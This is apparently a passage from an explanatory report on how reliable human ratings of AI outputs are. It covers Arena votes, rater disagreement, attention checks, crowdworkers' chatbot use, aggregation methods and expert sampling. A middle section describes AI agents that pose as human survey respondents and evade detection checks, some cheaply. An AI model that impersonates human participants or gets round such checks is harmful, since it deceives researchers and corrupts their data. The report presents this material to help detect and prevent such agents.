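| GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They thought experts disagreed with each other mostly because some questions had no true answer, and that voters disagreed with experts mostly because the voters missed factual errors.

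The result looks weaker when compared with the agreement expected by chance, ignoring ties (last column). Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 81.2% of the time and the first expert did so 89.4% of the time, so about 75% of their choices would have matched by chance, and 72.8% actually did. The votes correctly showed which model was much stronger, but a single vote was little help in predicting which answer that expert would choose. Voters did better when GPT-4 Turbo was compared with GPT-3.5, and there they agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did.

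Later studies of similar sites found that voters agreed with experts about as often as experts agreed with each other. In *VisionArena* (2024), where people ask about images, voters agreed with doctoral students 72% of the time when neither chose a tie, and the students agreed with one another 77% of the time. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), where people compare programs that they can run, two experienced programmers agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. Running a program lets a voter see whether it works, which may be why these votes matched the programmers' judgements so often.

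Surge AI reached a much harsher verdict, disagreeing with 52% of 500 Arena votes. The company sells human ratings to AI developers, so it benefits if free public votes look unreliable.

Arena has since used automated search agents to check more than two million claims from its conversations. Models that voters preferred were only slightly more accurate, and Arena calls preference and accuracy "largely orthogonal", meaning that one is a poor guide to the other. It now offers an alternative ranking that gives factual accuracy a weight of 25%.

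The relationship could be weak even if voters pay attention to facts, because a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims, and voters are right to mark it down. According to Fradkin and colleagues, accuracy influences votes more than anything else they measured, but mainly when an answer is badly wrong. They had a language model score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. With style held equal, the average voter would choose an answer scored 7 over one scored 3 73% of the time, but would choose an answer scored 10 over one scored 7 only 57% of the time. A longer-than-average answer would beat an otherwise identical one of average length 60% of the time, which fits the evidence that raters reward polish.

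The public's standards also change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. For 14 pairs of models that appeared often in both years, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher too, but in 2024 they chose the stronger model as consistently as before. A gold item can therefore go out of date if it is based on whether people found an answer acceptable, but should last longer if it is based on which answer they preferred.

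### Is disagreement noise or information?

The case for removing disagreement is strongest when a question has one correct answer. For example, a rater who approves a tenfold overdose has made an error rather than offered a different perspective. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that hides the true label.

Carelessness also distorts measurements of taste. When Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 10% of 55,000 Arena votes with random ones, two of the three models they followed moved five places in the ranking.

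Perspectivists take the opposing view that disagreement is valuable information (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, 2024). Their main argument is that majority voting erases minority opinions. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A. If developers train a reward model on every individual vote, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a lead of about 0.4 points. If they train it on the majority verdicts of large panels, A wins nearly every time, so the data contain almost no trace of the 40% who disagreed, and training keeps widening A's lead.

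*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two public collections of human preferences, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. Error alone accounted for fewer than a quarter of these disagreements, so a client who treated every one as a mistake would usually have been wrong.

Agreement statistics cannot separate mistakes from differences of opinion, so a client who removes raters for disagreeing may remove careful ones. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed computer science students unlimited time to judge answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students still agreed little, scoring between −0.12 and 0.27 on a version of kappa for more than two raters.

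Raters' reasons are more helpful for telling errors from different readings. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a study of how people interpret the unstated link between two pieces of text, examined the cues behind each label to estimate how much disagreement came from each source. A client can also avoid much of the problem by splitting a mixed question, so that experts judge whether the dose is right and patients judge whether the answer is clear. The client then needs to treat disagreement as error only for the dose.

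### Testing attention without testing opinion

A client can check whether people read the answers without checking what they think of them. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a public vote on AI models held at a conference and online, the organisers counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers. They also included comparisons with one off-topic answer that people should reject whatever their tastes. Voters passed 100 of these 102 checks, but 394 of the 1,685 ordinary votes failed the checks on reading time, so the off-topic answers alone would have caught very little.

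For HUMAINE, a language model monitored participants' messages for signs of low effort, such as one-word replies and repeated pasting, and warned people who showed them. Petrova and colleagues removed anyone who received three warnings, regardless of which model that person preferred. They removed fewer than 1.6% of participants.

Other methods come closer to testing opinions. Chiang and colleagues looked for suspicious Arena users by comparing their votes with earlier votes on the same models. In a small trial, the method identified 13 of 25 people who had entered repetitive or meaningless questions, and wrongly flagged one of 25 ordinary users. Because it flags unusual votes, it could also flag someone with unusual tastes. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. The second criterion is less neutral than the first, since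 a careful rater who sincerely found nothing unsafe would also give every conversation the same label.

Even a fair attention check can change whose views count. The 19 people removed from DICES included 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and 6 of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. They may all have been careless, but removing them reduced men from half of the panel to 45%. A client can recruit replacements from the same groups or give those groups' remaining members more weight, as Petrova and colleagues did using census figures. If one group fails a particular item far more often than others, the client should reread that item before rejecting anyone, because it may be testing opinion rather than attention.

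## Are the judgements still made by people?

A client who pays people to judge AI outputs may get a chatbot's judgements instead. A worker can show the question to a chatbot and submit its answer, with or without changes. She can also have an AI agent complete the whole study. An agent is a program that can open the web page and fill in the answers by itself. There is good evidence that chatbot use is common in some kinds of crowdwork, but researchers disagree about how much of a threat agents are.

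### Why a pass means less

According to research cited in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), language models can answer ordinary attention checks and comprehension questions, arguably better than people can. Passing such checks may therefore show only that a candidate has access to a model.

The earlier pass-mark calculation assumed nobody had such help. Suppose 140 of the 700 weak raters in that example consult a chatbot that gets 95% of the items right. These raters are 14% of the applicants, but 91% of them pass the nine-out-of-ten test, so they make up 34% of the panel. Requiring ten out of ten raises their share to 44%, because good raters make mistakes more often than the chatbot.

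Ratings that crowdworkers get from a chatbot might satisfy a client who wants only correct answers, but that client could have asked the chatbot directly for much less money. The ratings are worthless to a client who wants to know what people think, however accurate the chatbot is. A reward model trained on them learns to predict the chatbot's judgements instead of people's.

Ratings that workers get from a chatbot also make it circular to check an LLM judge against "human" ratings. Suppose a judge agrees with people 70% of the time and with a certain chatbot 90% of the time. If 30% of the supposedly human ratings come from that chatbot, the measured agreement is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 90% = 76%. This overstates how often the judge agrees with people, and the error grows as more workers use the chatbot.

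### Workers who consult a chatbot

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 study in which 161 Prolific workers summarised the abstracts of scientific papers, a task that is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot. The workers were given no instructions about AI. The researchers trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before chatbots were common and on summaries by ChatGPT and GPT-4. They used it to estimate that about a third of the workers' summaries came from a language model.

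The classifier could be wrong about any one summary, but the workers' behaviour supports the overall estimate. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries from workers who had copied or pasted text, compared with 9% of the others, although it had no information about copying.

Veselovsky and colleagues then divided 720 workers into nine groups to test ways of discouraging chatbot use. They asked some workers directly not to use a language model and others, vaguely, to use their own words. They also made chatbot use harder for some by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. Estimated use was 27.6% with no restrictions and 15.9% when workers got both the direct request and the image. The vague request made no clear difference.

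Asking workers afterwards missed most of the chatbot use. Only 11 of the 31 people who showed the most reliable signs of it admitted it. The direct request also had a drawback, as workers who received it included fewer of the abstract's key terms in their summaries.

The flagged summaries resembled one another more than the human-written ones did. If chatbots' ratings are similarly uniform, workers who use chatbots will tend to agree with one another, and a client who selects raters for high agreement will favour those workers.

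In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed people about their views on drones collecting their data. The survey had multiple-choice and open questions, and the researchers recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They recruited from Prolific and Mechanical Turk, limiting both samples to people in the United States with approval rates above 98%. They flagged anyone who admitted using a chatbot or who repeatedly moved text in and out of the survey in a way that suggested it.

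They flagged 8% of the participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants, but none on Prolific, also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together. The approval filter was the same on both platforms, so it cannot explain why chatbot use was low on Prolific.

The groups were small, with 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure represents four people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance, but Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a chatbot. Someone who wrote their answers in another program and pasted them in would have looked like a chatbot user.

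The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a sign of chatbot use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text, or tried to, on a page with an open question. People copy text for many reasons, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on chatbot use than an estimate of it.

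Xu and Malkin also tried two remedies. They asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and flagged none of them, but the drop from four people to none could easily be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copy and paste for 51 participants. They estimated that at least 27.5% of this group still used a chatbot, and 29.4% did not read the questions and gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about combining personal data.

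### Agents that complete the whole study

The alarm about agents began with *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025). Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an agent that answered surveys as an invented person. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response". According to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys Scientists Rely On*, the agent escaped detection 99.8% of the time and cost about five cents per survey, compared with the $1.50 a person would typically earn.

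Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, accept that AI poses challenges for surveys but argue that Westwood overstated them. They distinguish three cases that he had conflated: a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that operates on a platform with no human involvement. Westwood demonstrated the second. The third kind of agent would need a credible account and have to behave believably across many studies while the platform compared its behaviour with everyone else's. Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody could check his main results.

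The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply in May 2026, and the reply's authors posted it online. One of them, Gordon, works for Prolific, and another, Rothschild, used to advise the company. Their distinction is still useful, but it should only partly reassure a client, because a verified worker can give an agent the link to a qualification study, and the agent then needs no account of its own.

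Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Their main test flagged 11 to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk as AI agents and at most 1% on every other platform. Even the flagged respondents may not have been using modern AI. They answered inconsistently and understood little, like the simple scripted bots that have troubled online surveys for years. By contrast, three chatbots that the researchers had take the survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

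Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that in a trial the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. The AI surveys came from only five systems, one of them Prolific's own, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the tool would catch an agent designed to avoid detection. Westwood, who had declined to join the study, pointed out that outsiders cannot verify the results because they have no access to the tool.

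Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, all of whom work at universities, published their method and data. (An earlier preprint of the study circulated as Chen et al.) They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, so that they knew which responses were human. Some of the tests were useless because many real people failed them. They kept five that people rarely failed and agents often did, and counted how many participants on each platform failed at least one:

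| Participants from | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In-person sessions | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

On Prolific, 12 people failed. At the in-person rate, about five would have failed by accident. The difference in failure rates between the two groups was not statistically significant.

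These rates are much higher than those of Gordon and colleagues, which may be partly because people who look up an answer or paste in a chatbot's text could also fail the tests. Mechanical Turk was by far the worst platform in both studies, and neither found many agents on Prolific. For a client recruiting on Prolific today, people who consult chatbots or don't pay attention are probably a bigger problem than agents. Gordon and colleagues similarly found that differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or chatbot help.

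Suspect responses can change a study's result when they are common. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Without the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average.

### Will agents stay rare?

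Zhang and colleagues argue that agents able to evade their tests would lose money. They had an expert build one with full knowledge of the tests and the chance to practise on the survey. The tests never caught it, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, and it took almost three times as long as a person. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary on the study, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) call this protection "not very reassuring" because AI agents have been getting cheaper so quickly.

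Some agents already cost almost nothing to run. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents each complete a survey 40 times. Three of the agents used a language model that anyone can download and free software for controlling a web browser. They ran on the researchers' own computer, so the only cost per survey was electricity, not counting the price of a powerful machine. The others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. The free agents completed the survey about as well as the commercial ones and passed most of the checks.

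Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. Zhang and colleagues' undetected agent was expensive, and the free ones could be detected. Westwood's agent was cheap and passed his own checks. But when Zhang and colleagues gave commercial agents an improved version of his instructions and let them work alone, their tests caught every one. None of these experiments produced a cheap agent that could pass a varied set of tests it had not been designed for. However, the experiments used models from early 2026 or earlier, and Rilla and colleagues did not try to make their agents behave more like humans.

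Rilla and colleagues also compared the agents' answers with those of 3,242 people on Prolific. Participants had written the first words that came to mind about artificial intelligence, rated their trust in it and knowledge of it from 0 to 10, and explained one of the ratings. The agents differed from people far more in what they wrote than in their timing or ratings. The free agents' text was the least like people's, although their timing was closer to people's than the commercial agents' timing was.

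This comparison is between averages, so it does not show how often a single respondent's text would reveal an agent. The human answers came from an online platform, and a few may have involved AI. But the difference between text and ratings was large for all nine agents, so agents would be harder to detect in a study that collects only ratings.

Platforms could demand stronger proof that a person is present. Tchernichovski and Jacoby suggest video monitoring or eye tracking, which are harder to fake than typing patterns. They warn that this means more surveillance, and that undocumented workers and political minorities are among the people most likely to refuse it. A study of what offends the public could then miss some of the opinions it was meant to collect.

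### Rating tasks leave less to examine

Most of this research is about surveys and writing, and none of these studies measured how many ratings of AI outputs come from AI. A rater who picks the better of two answers may submit only a click, which leaves no text to check for signs of AI use.

When raters only click, some of the best evidence on whether a person made the judgement is lost. The most effective of Zhang and colleagues' tests examined how participants typed, and by itself it caught 37 of the 41 people flagged on Mechanical Turk. Prolific's check for chatbot use also needs typed text, because it examines answers to free-text questions. Clients whose raters only choose between answers can still use Prolific's separate check for agents, which launched in February 2026 and monitors every question. In *AI agent debate*, Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says that the agent check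 was 100% accurate in internal testing. The company refunds double the cost of any response in which it finds an agent.

Workers may also automate tasks that require no writing. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, studied 39 Prolific participants in a reaction-time experiment. Several had response times that looked more like simulated data than like a person's. This is weak evidence, because the researchers did not know who was human, and the suspicious features did not all appear in the same participants. Veselovsky and colleagues expected chatbot use to spread to multiple-choice tasks, but they did not test this.

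In Xu and Malkin's survey, however, participants flagged for chatbot use did worse than the others on a multiple-choice comprehension question that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered correctly. Only 67.4% of them got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people had a chatbot write their open answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention, which is even less work than asking a chatbot.

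If workers treat rating tasks in the same way, carelessness may be a bigger problem in the main study than secret chatbot use. But workers who guessed would usually fail a qualification study, so someone could use a chatbot to pass it and then guess through the paid work. To the client, that worker would look the same as a skilled rater who had stopped trying.

Asking raters to explain their choices gives the client text to examine, but the text can be misleading. A rater who struggles to write may make the choice herself and have a chatbot phrase the reason. If the client then removes her, it loses a human judgement.

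### What researchers do about it

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. One hundred of them had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 58 of those had used crowdwork to evaluate AI outputs. Forty-four of the 100 had seen signs of language model use in their data. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew better what to look for.

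The survey probably attracted researchers who were already worried about the problem, and it asked only about written answers. Researchers who collect only ratings would have been much less likely to notice the problem.

Of the 44 who had seen language model use, 41 had expected it and 31 had taken precautions. The most common were warnings, which 21 used, and attention checks, which 19 used. Attention checks are a poor defence against chatbots. Ten had disabled copy and paste.

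The signs that made researchers suspicious were not much better. Writing style and unusually fast work were the most common, each named by 28 of the 44. Speed is an unreliable sign. In Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment, workers who admitted using a model took about 22% less time than the others, but the people Xu and Malkin flagged tended to take longer.

Researchers also handled suspect answers differently. Twenty-five of the 44 excluded them, while six kept them in the data without marking them. Seventeen rejected workers' submissions, and 13 took no action against any worker. A researcher who relies on style or speed to identify suspect answers will sometimes reject a person who did the work herself.

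## How can a study check and improve its raters' judgements?

Even real, attentive people will make mistakes. A researcher can reduce these errors by combining several judgements of each item. She can then measure the errors that remain by comparing some of the combined results with answers she trusts.

### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose each of five raters has a 70% chance of judging an answer correctly, and one rater's mistakes have no connection with another's. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

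10 × 0.7^3 × 0.3^2 + 5 × 0.7^4 × 0.3 + 0.7^5 = 0.84

If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 0.32, so voting makes the result worse:

| Raters per item | Majority right, if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |

Raters can do worse than guessing on a yes/no question when the outputs mislead them. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, evaluators correctly judged only 42% of a trained model's answers.

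Real raters' mistakes are usually correlated, because the same things mislead them. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) point out the extreme case, where voting changes nothing because every rater is right on some items and every rater is wrong on the others. In a milder case, raters are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the items but only 30% of the time on the rest, which contain a confident false claim. Each rater is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority of five is right 79% of the time, and adding more raters would never raise that above 81%, because a bigger panel is more likely to get the misleading items wrong.

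Averaging scores has a similar limit. If the errors of k raters have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the panel's average is only as precise as that of this many independent raters:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, five raters are worth 2.3 independent ones and a hundred are worth 3.3.

The loss can be severe for panels of language models, which learn from much the same text. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models answer three sets of questions about what follows from a text. Measured by their mistakes, the 32 models were worth about two independent votes. They also reproduced the split of opinion among people about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. In panels of five or seven models, replacing one or two of the most accurate with less accurate ones that made different mistakes raised the panel's accuracy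 slightly. The same might be true of people, which would be a reason to recruit raters with different backgrounds, but Li and colleagues tested only models.

### How reliable is an average?

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters, R_k, from the reliability of a single rater, R:

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With five raters and a single-rater reliability of 0.49:

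(5 × 0.49) / (1 + 4 × 0.49) = 2.45 / 2.96 = 0.83

These are the figures for SummEval's crowdworkers, whose average scores were reliable but almost unrelated to the experts'. The formula counts everything the raters have in common as part of the measurement. If they all reward a confident tone, their scores will correlate, and the calculated reliability will be high even though the scores measure the wrong thing.

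Researchers can use the formula to decide how many raters to hire. Raising the reliability from 0.83 to 0.90 would take ten raters instead of five. The English teachers who rated stories had an alpha of only 0.14 for coherence, so the average of three teachers' ratings of a story would have a reliability of about 0.33. Reaching 0.83 would take about 30 teachers.

### Giving better raters more weight

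A majority vote gives a careful rater and a careless one the same say. The Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method from 1979, estimates how much to trust each rater without an answer key:

1. Give every item a provisional label, usually the majority's.
2. Treat those labels as correct and count how often each rater gives each answer to each kind of item. This produces a table of error rates for every rater.
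3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each possible label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities hardly change.

Suppose the model has estimated that 30% of a chatbot's claims are false. Anna flags 90% of false claims, while Ben and Carla each flag only 40%. All three wrongly flag 5% of true claims. Anna now flags a claim that Ben and Carla accept. If the claim is false, the chance of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324. If it is true, the chance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the claim is false:

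(0.3 × 0.324) / (0.3 × 0.324 + 0.7 × 0.045) = 0.75

The majority accepts the claim, but the model sides with Anna.

The model fails when raters share mistakes. If Ben and Carla both tend to believe confident claims, they will often outvote Anna in step 1. Step 2 will then make them look accurate and Anna look unreliable, and each repetition can strengthen the error. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) warns about this in language models in particular, and cites a proof that correlated errors can reverse which label is most probable.

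Dawid–Skene also assumes that a rater is equally likely to make a given mistake on every item of the same kind, so it cannot represent differences in difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends a related model, GLAD, when some items are much harder than others. GLAD estimates one difficulty for each item and one ability for each rater, but it cannot represent a rater who misses false claims but rarely flags true ones as false. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a rival method for LLM judges, argues that Dawid–Skene is also the wrong model for rating scales when quality varies continuously, because it treats each score as a separate category. On a five-point scale, it needs a table of 25 entries for each rater, and twelve judgements from a worker are too few to estimate that table well.

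Knowing the correct answers to a few items helps with several of these problems. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid–Skene to combine labels from two language models. A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two raters, so the researchers took their starting estimates from 400 human labels instead.

### Gold items and repeated items

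A qualification study tests people only before they start the job, so a careful researcher also mixes gold items, which have known correct answers, into the main study. The best gold items look like ordinary items, because raters who can recognise them may try hard only on those. For example, a gold item could be a real chatbot answer in which the researcher has changed one fact.

Gold items measure a panel's accuracy much better than one rater's. Suppose 40 raters judge 100 items each, ten of which are gold. A rater who gets eight of the ten right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so the researcher should remove only people who fail badly. The panel gives 400 answers to gold items, which is enough for a fairly precise estimate of its overall accuracy. But if everyone sees the same ten, the estimate depends heavily on which ten the researcher chose, so it is better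 to prepare a larger set and give each rater a different selection.

Removing raters late is expensive because the researcher has usually already paid them. Hartmann had to discard the work of 23 of his 41 crowdworkers who claimed a skill in English, mainly because of inattention. That raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33, while 100 usable labels from linguistics students cost $68.75.

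A study can estimate an upper limit on its raters' accuracy by showing them some items twice, preferably days apart. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same answer again 68% of the time. If a yes/no question has a correct answer, a rater with that consistency can be right at most 80% of the time. Someone who is right 80% of the time on every item gives the same answer twice with probability 0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68, and any higher accuracy would make them more consistent. This assumes that raters do not remember their first answers. Repeating items does not give a lower limit on accuracy, since a rater can make the same mistake every time.

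### How many items should experts judge?

For questions on which experts have authority, the most informative check is to have them judge a random sample of the main study's items without seeing the crowd's answers. If the crowd matches the experts on a share p of n items, the 95% interval extends about this far either way:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 80% agreement on 100 items, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.078, or about 8 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 72% to 88%. With 400 items, the margin shrinks to about 4 points, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as much expert work.

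The percentage alone can conceal a serious problem. Here the crowd agrees with the experts equally often on two chatbots' answers:

| | Experts: correct | Crowd: correct | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Chatbot B | 70% | 50% | 80% |

The crowd's mistakes about A are all wrong answers that it accepted, and its mistakes about B are all right answers that it rejected, so it ranks the worse chatbot first. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that with 80% agreement, a system's score can be wrong by up to 20 points in either direction. They also found less extreme distortions in practice. When they used Meta's Llama 3 70B to supply the answers to a general-knowledge test, it was right 79% of the time, but its answers still put the ten leading models in a very different order from the true one. A researcher who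 compares systems should therefore count the two kinds of mistake separately for each system.

She can also use the expert sample to correct the crowd's result. Suppose the crowd accepts 72% of all a chatbot's answers. On the sample that experts also judged, the crowd accepted 74% and the experts 61%. She adds the difference to the overall figure:

0.72 + (0.61 − 0.74) = 0.59

This saves more expert work when the cheap judgements follow the experts' more closely. With a correlation of ρ and plenty of cheap judgements, a refined version of this correction makes each expert judgement worth up to 1 / (1 − ρ^2) judgements. At a correlation of 0.6, 100 expert judgements can give an estimate as precise as about 156 would give on their own. Dorner and colleagues studied LLM judges, but their mathematics also covers crowdworkers who stand in for experts. They prove that a judge no more accurate than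 the model it evaluates can at most double the effective size of the expert sample. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

### More crowdworkers, fewer experts or an LLM judge?

Suppose a client has $2,000 to find out how often a chatbot's answers are factually correct. A crowd judgement costs $0.25, an expert judgement $5 and an LLM judgement $0.01. In truth, 80% of the answers are correct, and the crowd's and the LLM judge's verdicts each correlate at 0.6 with the experts'.

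| What the client buys | 95% interval, in points | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd judgements of 8,000 answers | ±0.9 | Unknown |
| Expert judgements of 400 answers | ±3.9 | None, if the experts are right |
| Crowd judgements of 2,000 answers, with experts checking 300 | ±3.8 | Corrected |
| LLM judgements of 5,000 answers, with experts checking 390 | ±3.2 | Corrected |

The crowd on its own has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't account for mistakes the raters share. Adding a crowd to the experts brings almost no benefit here, because the same money would have paid for 100 more expert judgements. Adding the LLM judge helps more, simply because it is so cheap. But if the client wants to know which answers the public prefers, a representative crowd is the best choice.

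Labelling prices vary widely. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowd labels for one example cost £0.41. A language model on the researchers' own hardware would have cost at most a quarter of a cent per example, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro would have cost about 36 cents, almost as much as the crowd. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that cancer specialists can charge up to $500 an hour for labelling, and explores how to choose the items that make the best use of their time.

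A client who only wants to know which of two systems is better should usually collect one judgement on each of many items rather than several on each of fewer items. Dorner and Hardt prove this for programs that sort items into two categories. Taking the majority of three judgements per item makes the measured gap between the programs at most 1.5 times as large, whereas using those judgements on three times as many items reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The advice assumes that raters do better than chance, that their mistakes don't favour the worse program and that extra items are cheap. The client should still have several people judge some of the items, since there is otherwise no way to measure agreement between raters.

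When labels are used to train a model, the best choice between more labels and better ones can depend on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels at $1 each with poor ones at $0.10. Buying only poor labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best from $256 up to about $1,000, and buying only good labels worked best above $1,024.

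### Does a judge that beats the raters have to be right?

*HumanAgencyBench* appears to provide strong evidence for using LLM judges. In this preregistered study, OpenAI's o3 had an agreement of 0.583 with the crowd's average score, compared with 0.320 for individual workers, and the 95% intervals around the two figures are far from overlapping.

But a single worker is easy for an automated judge to beat. Her score includes her own errors and quirks, which mostly cancel out in the average of several workers. A judge that applies any standard consistently has an advantage over her, even if the standard is wrong. If all the workers reward long answers, each with some random variation, a program that only counts words could agree with their average better than any of them does. Comparing the judge with the average of a second group of workers would be fairer, though even a win there would only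 show that the judge predicts crowds well.

Other language models' scores largely agreed with o3's. Four judge models agreed with one another at 0.72 to 0.80 and ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on the choice of judge, but the judges may share mistakes, as Li and colleagues' 32 models did. *HumanAgencyBench* warns that crowdworkers are not a source of truth about these responses and suggests recruiting experts, such as professional teachers to judge whether a chatbot encourages learning. If those experts scored the responses without seeing the other scores, their scores could show whether o3 or the crowd was more accurate.

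### Dividing the work between people and models

Recent studies have tried to send human raters the items where they are most useful. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 13 language models and three doctoral students labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In the studies with higher overall agreement among the students, two randomly chosen models gave different labels about 8% of the time on texts where the students were unanimous, and 25% of the time on texts where they were split. Comparing models' labels is therefore a cheap way to find contested items for people to review.

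The review can also expose bad instructions. In one of the 14 tasks, the researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and the students' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the newer models improved too, but two small ones got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder to follow.

People who review only the items that the models disagree on will never catch a mistake that all the models make, and every model may miss the same fluent false claim. The researchers advise starting with a random sample that people label themselves. A client who has AI outputs rated should also keep adding random items throughout.

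It is less clear when a language model can replace a human rater. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a model labelled evaluative language more accurately than linguists in training and about as well as a senior researcher. The researchers still advise checking a model's accuracy again for every new task. They also regretted not asking annotators to mark the words behind each label, because they could not tell what the annotators had been reacting to. In *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026), replacing any one of the four human annotators with a language model significantly reduced the panel's agreement. This shows that the models labelled differently from the people, but not that they were wrong, because the task was so ambiguous that the two experts on the panel agreed with each other less than an expert did with a non-expert.

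A study that combines human labels with a language model's probabilities needs to compare the result with what the same labels could achieve alone, because a good result might come entirely from the human labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) includes this comparison in its design, which adds language models' probabilities to a few hundred human judgements.

### What should a paper report?

Readers can judge a panel only if the researchers describe it. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provides a standard form for this. Belz and Thomson (2024) revised the form in *HEDS 3.0* after using it in many experiments, including attempts to reproduce earlier ones. Researchers should ideally complete the form before the study begins and update it afterwards.

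Researchers use the form to report how they recruited and trained the raters, whether the raters were experts in the subject, and whether any of them knew the researchers. They also report the exact question that raters saw, how they calculated the sample size, and any quality checks, such as outputs known to be good or bad. The 2021 version includes questions about how the researchers combined the judgements, and whether they measured agreement between raters and between each rater's repeated answers.

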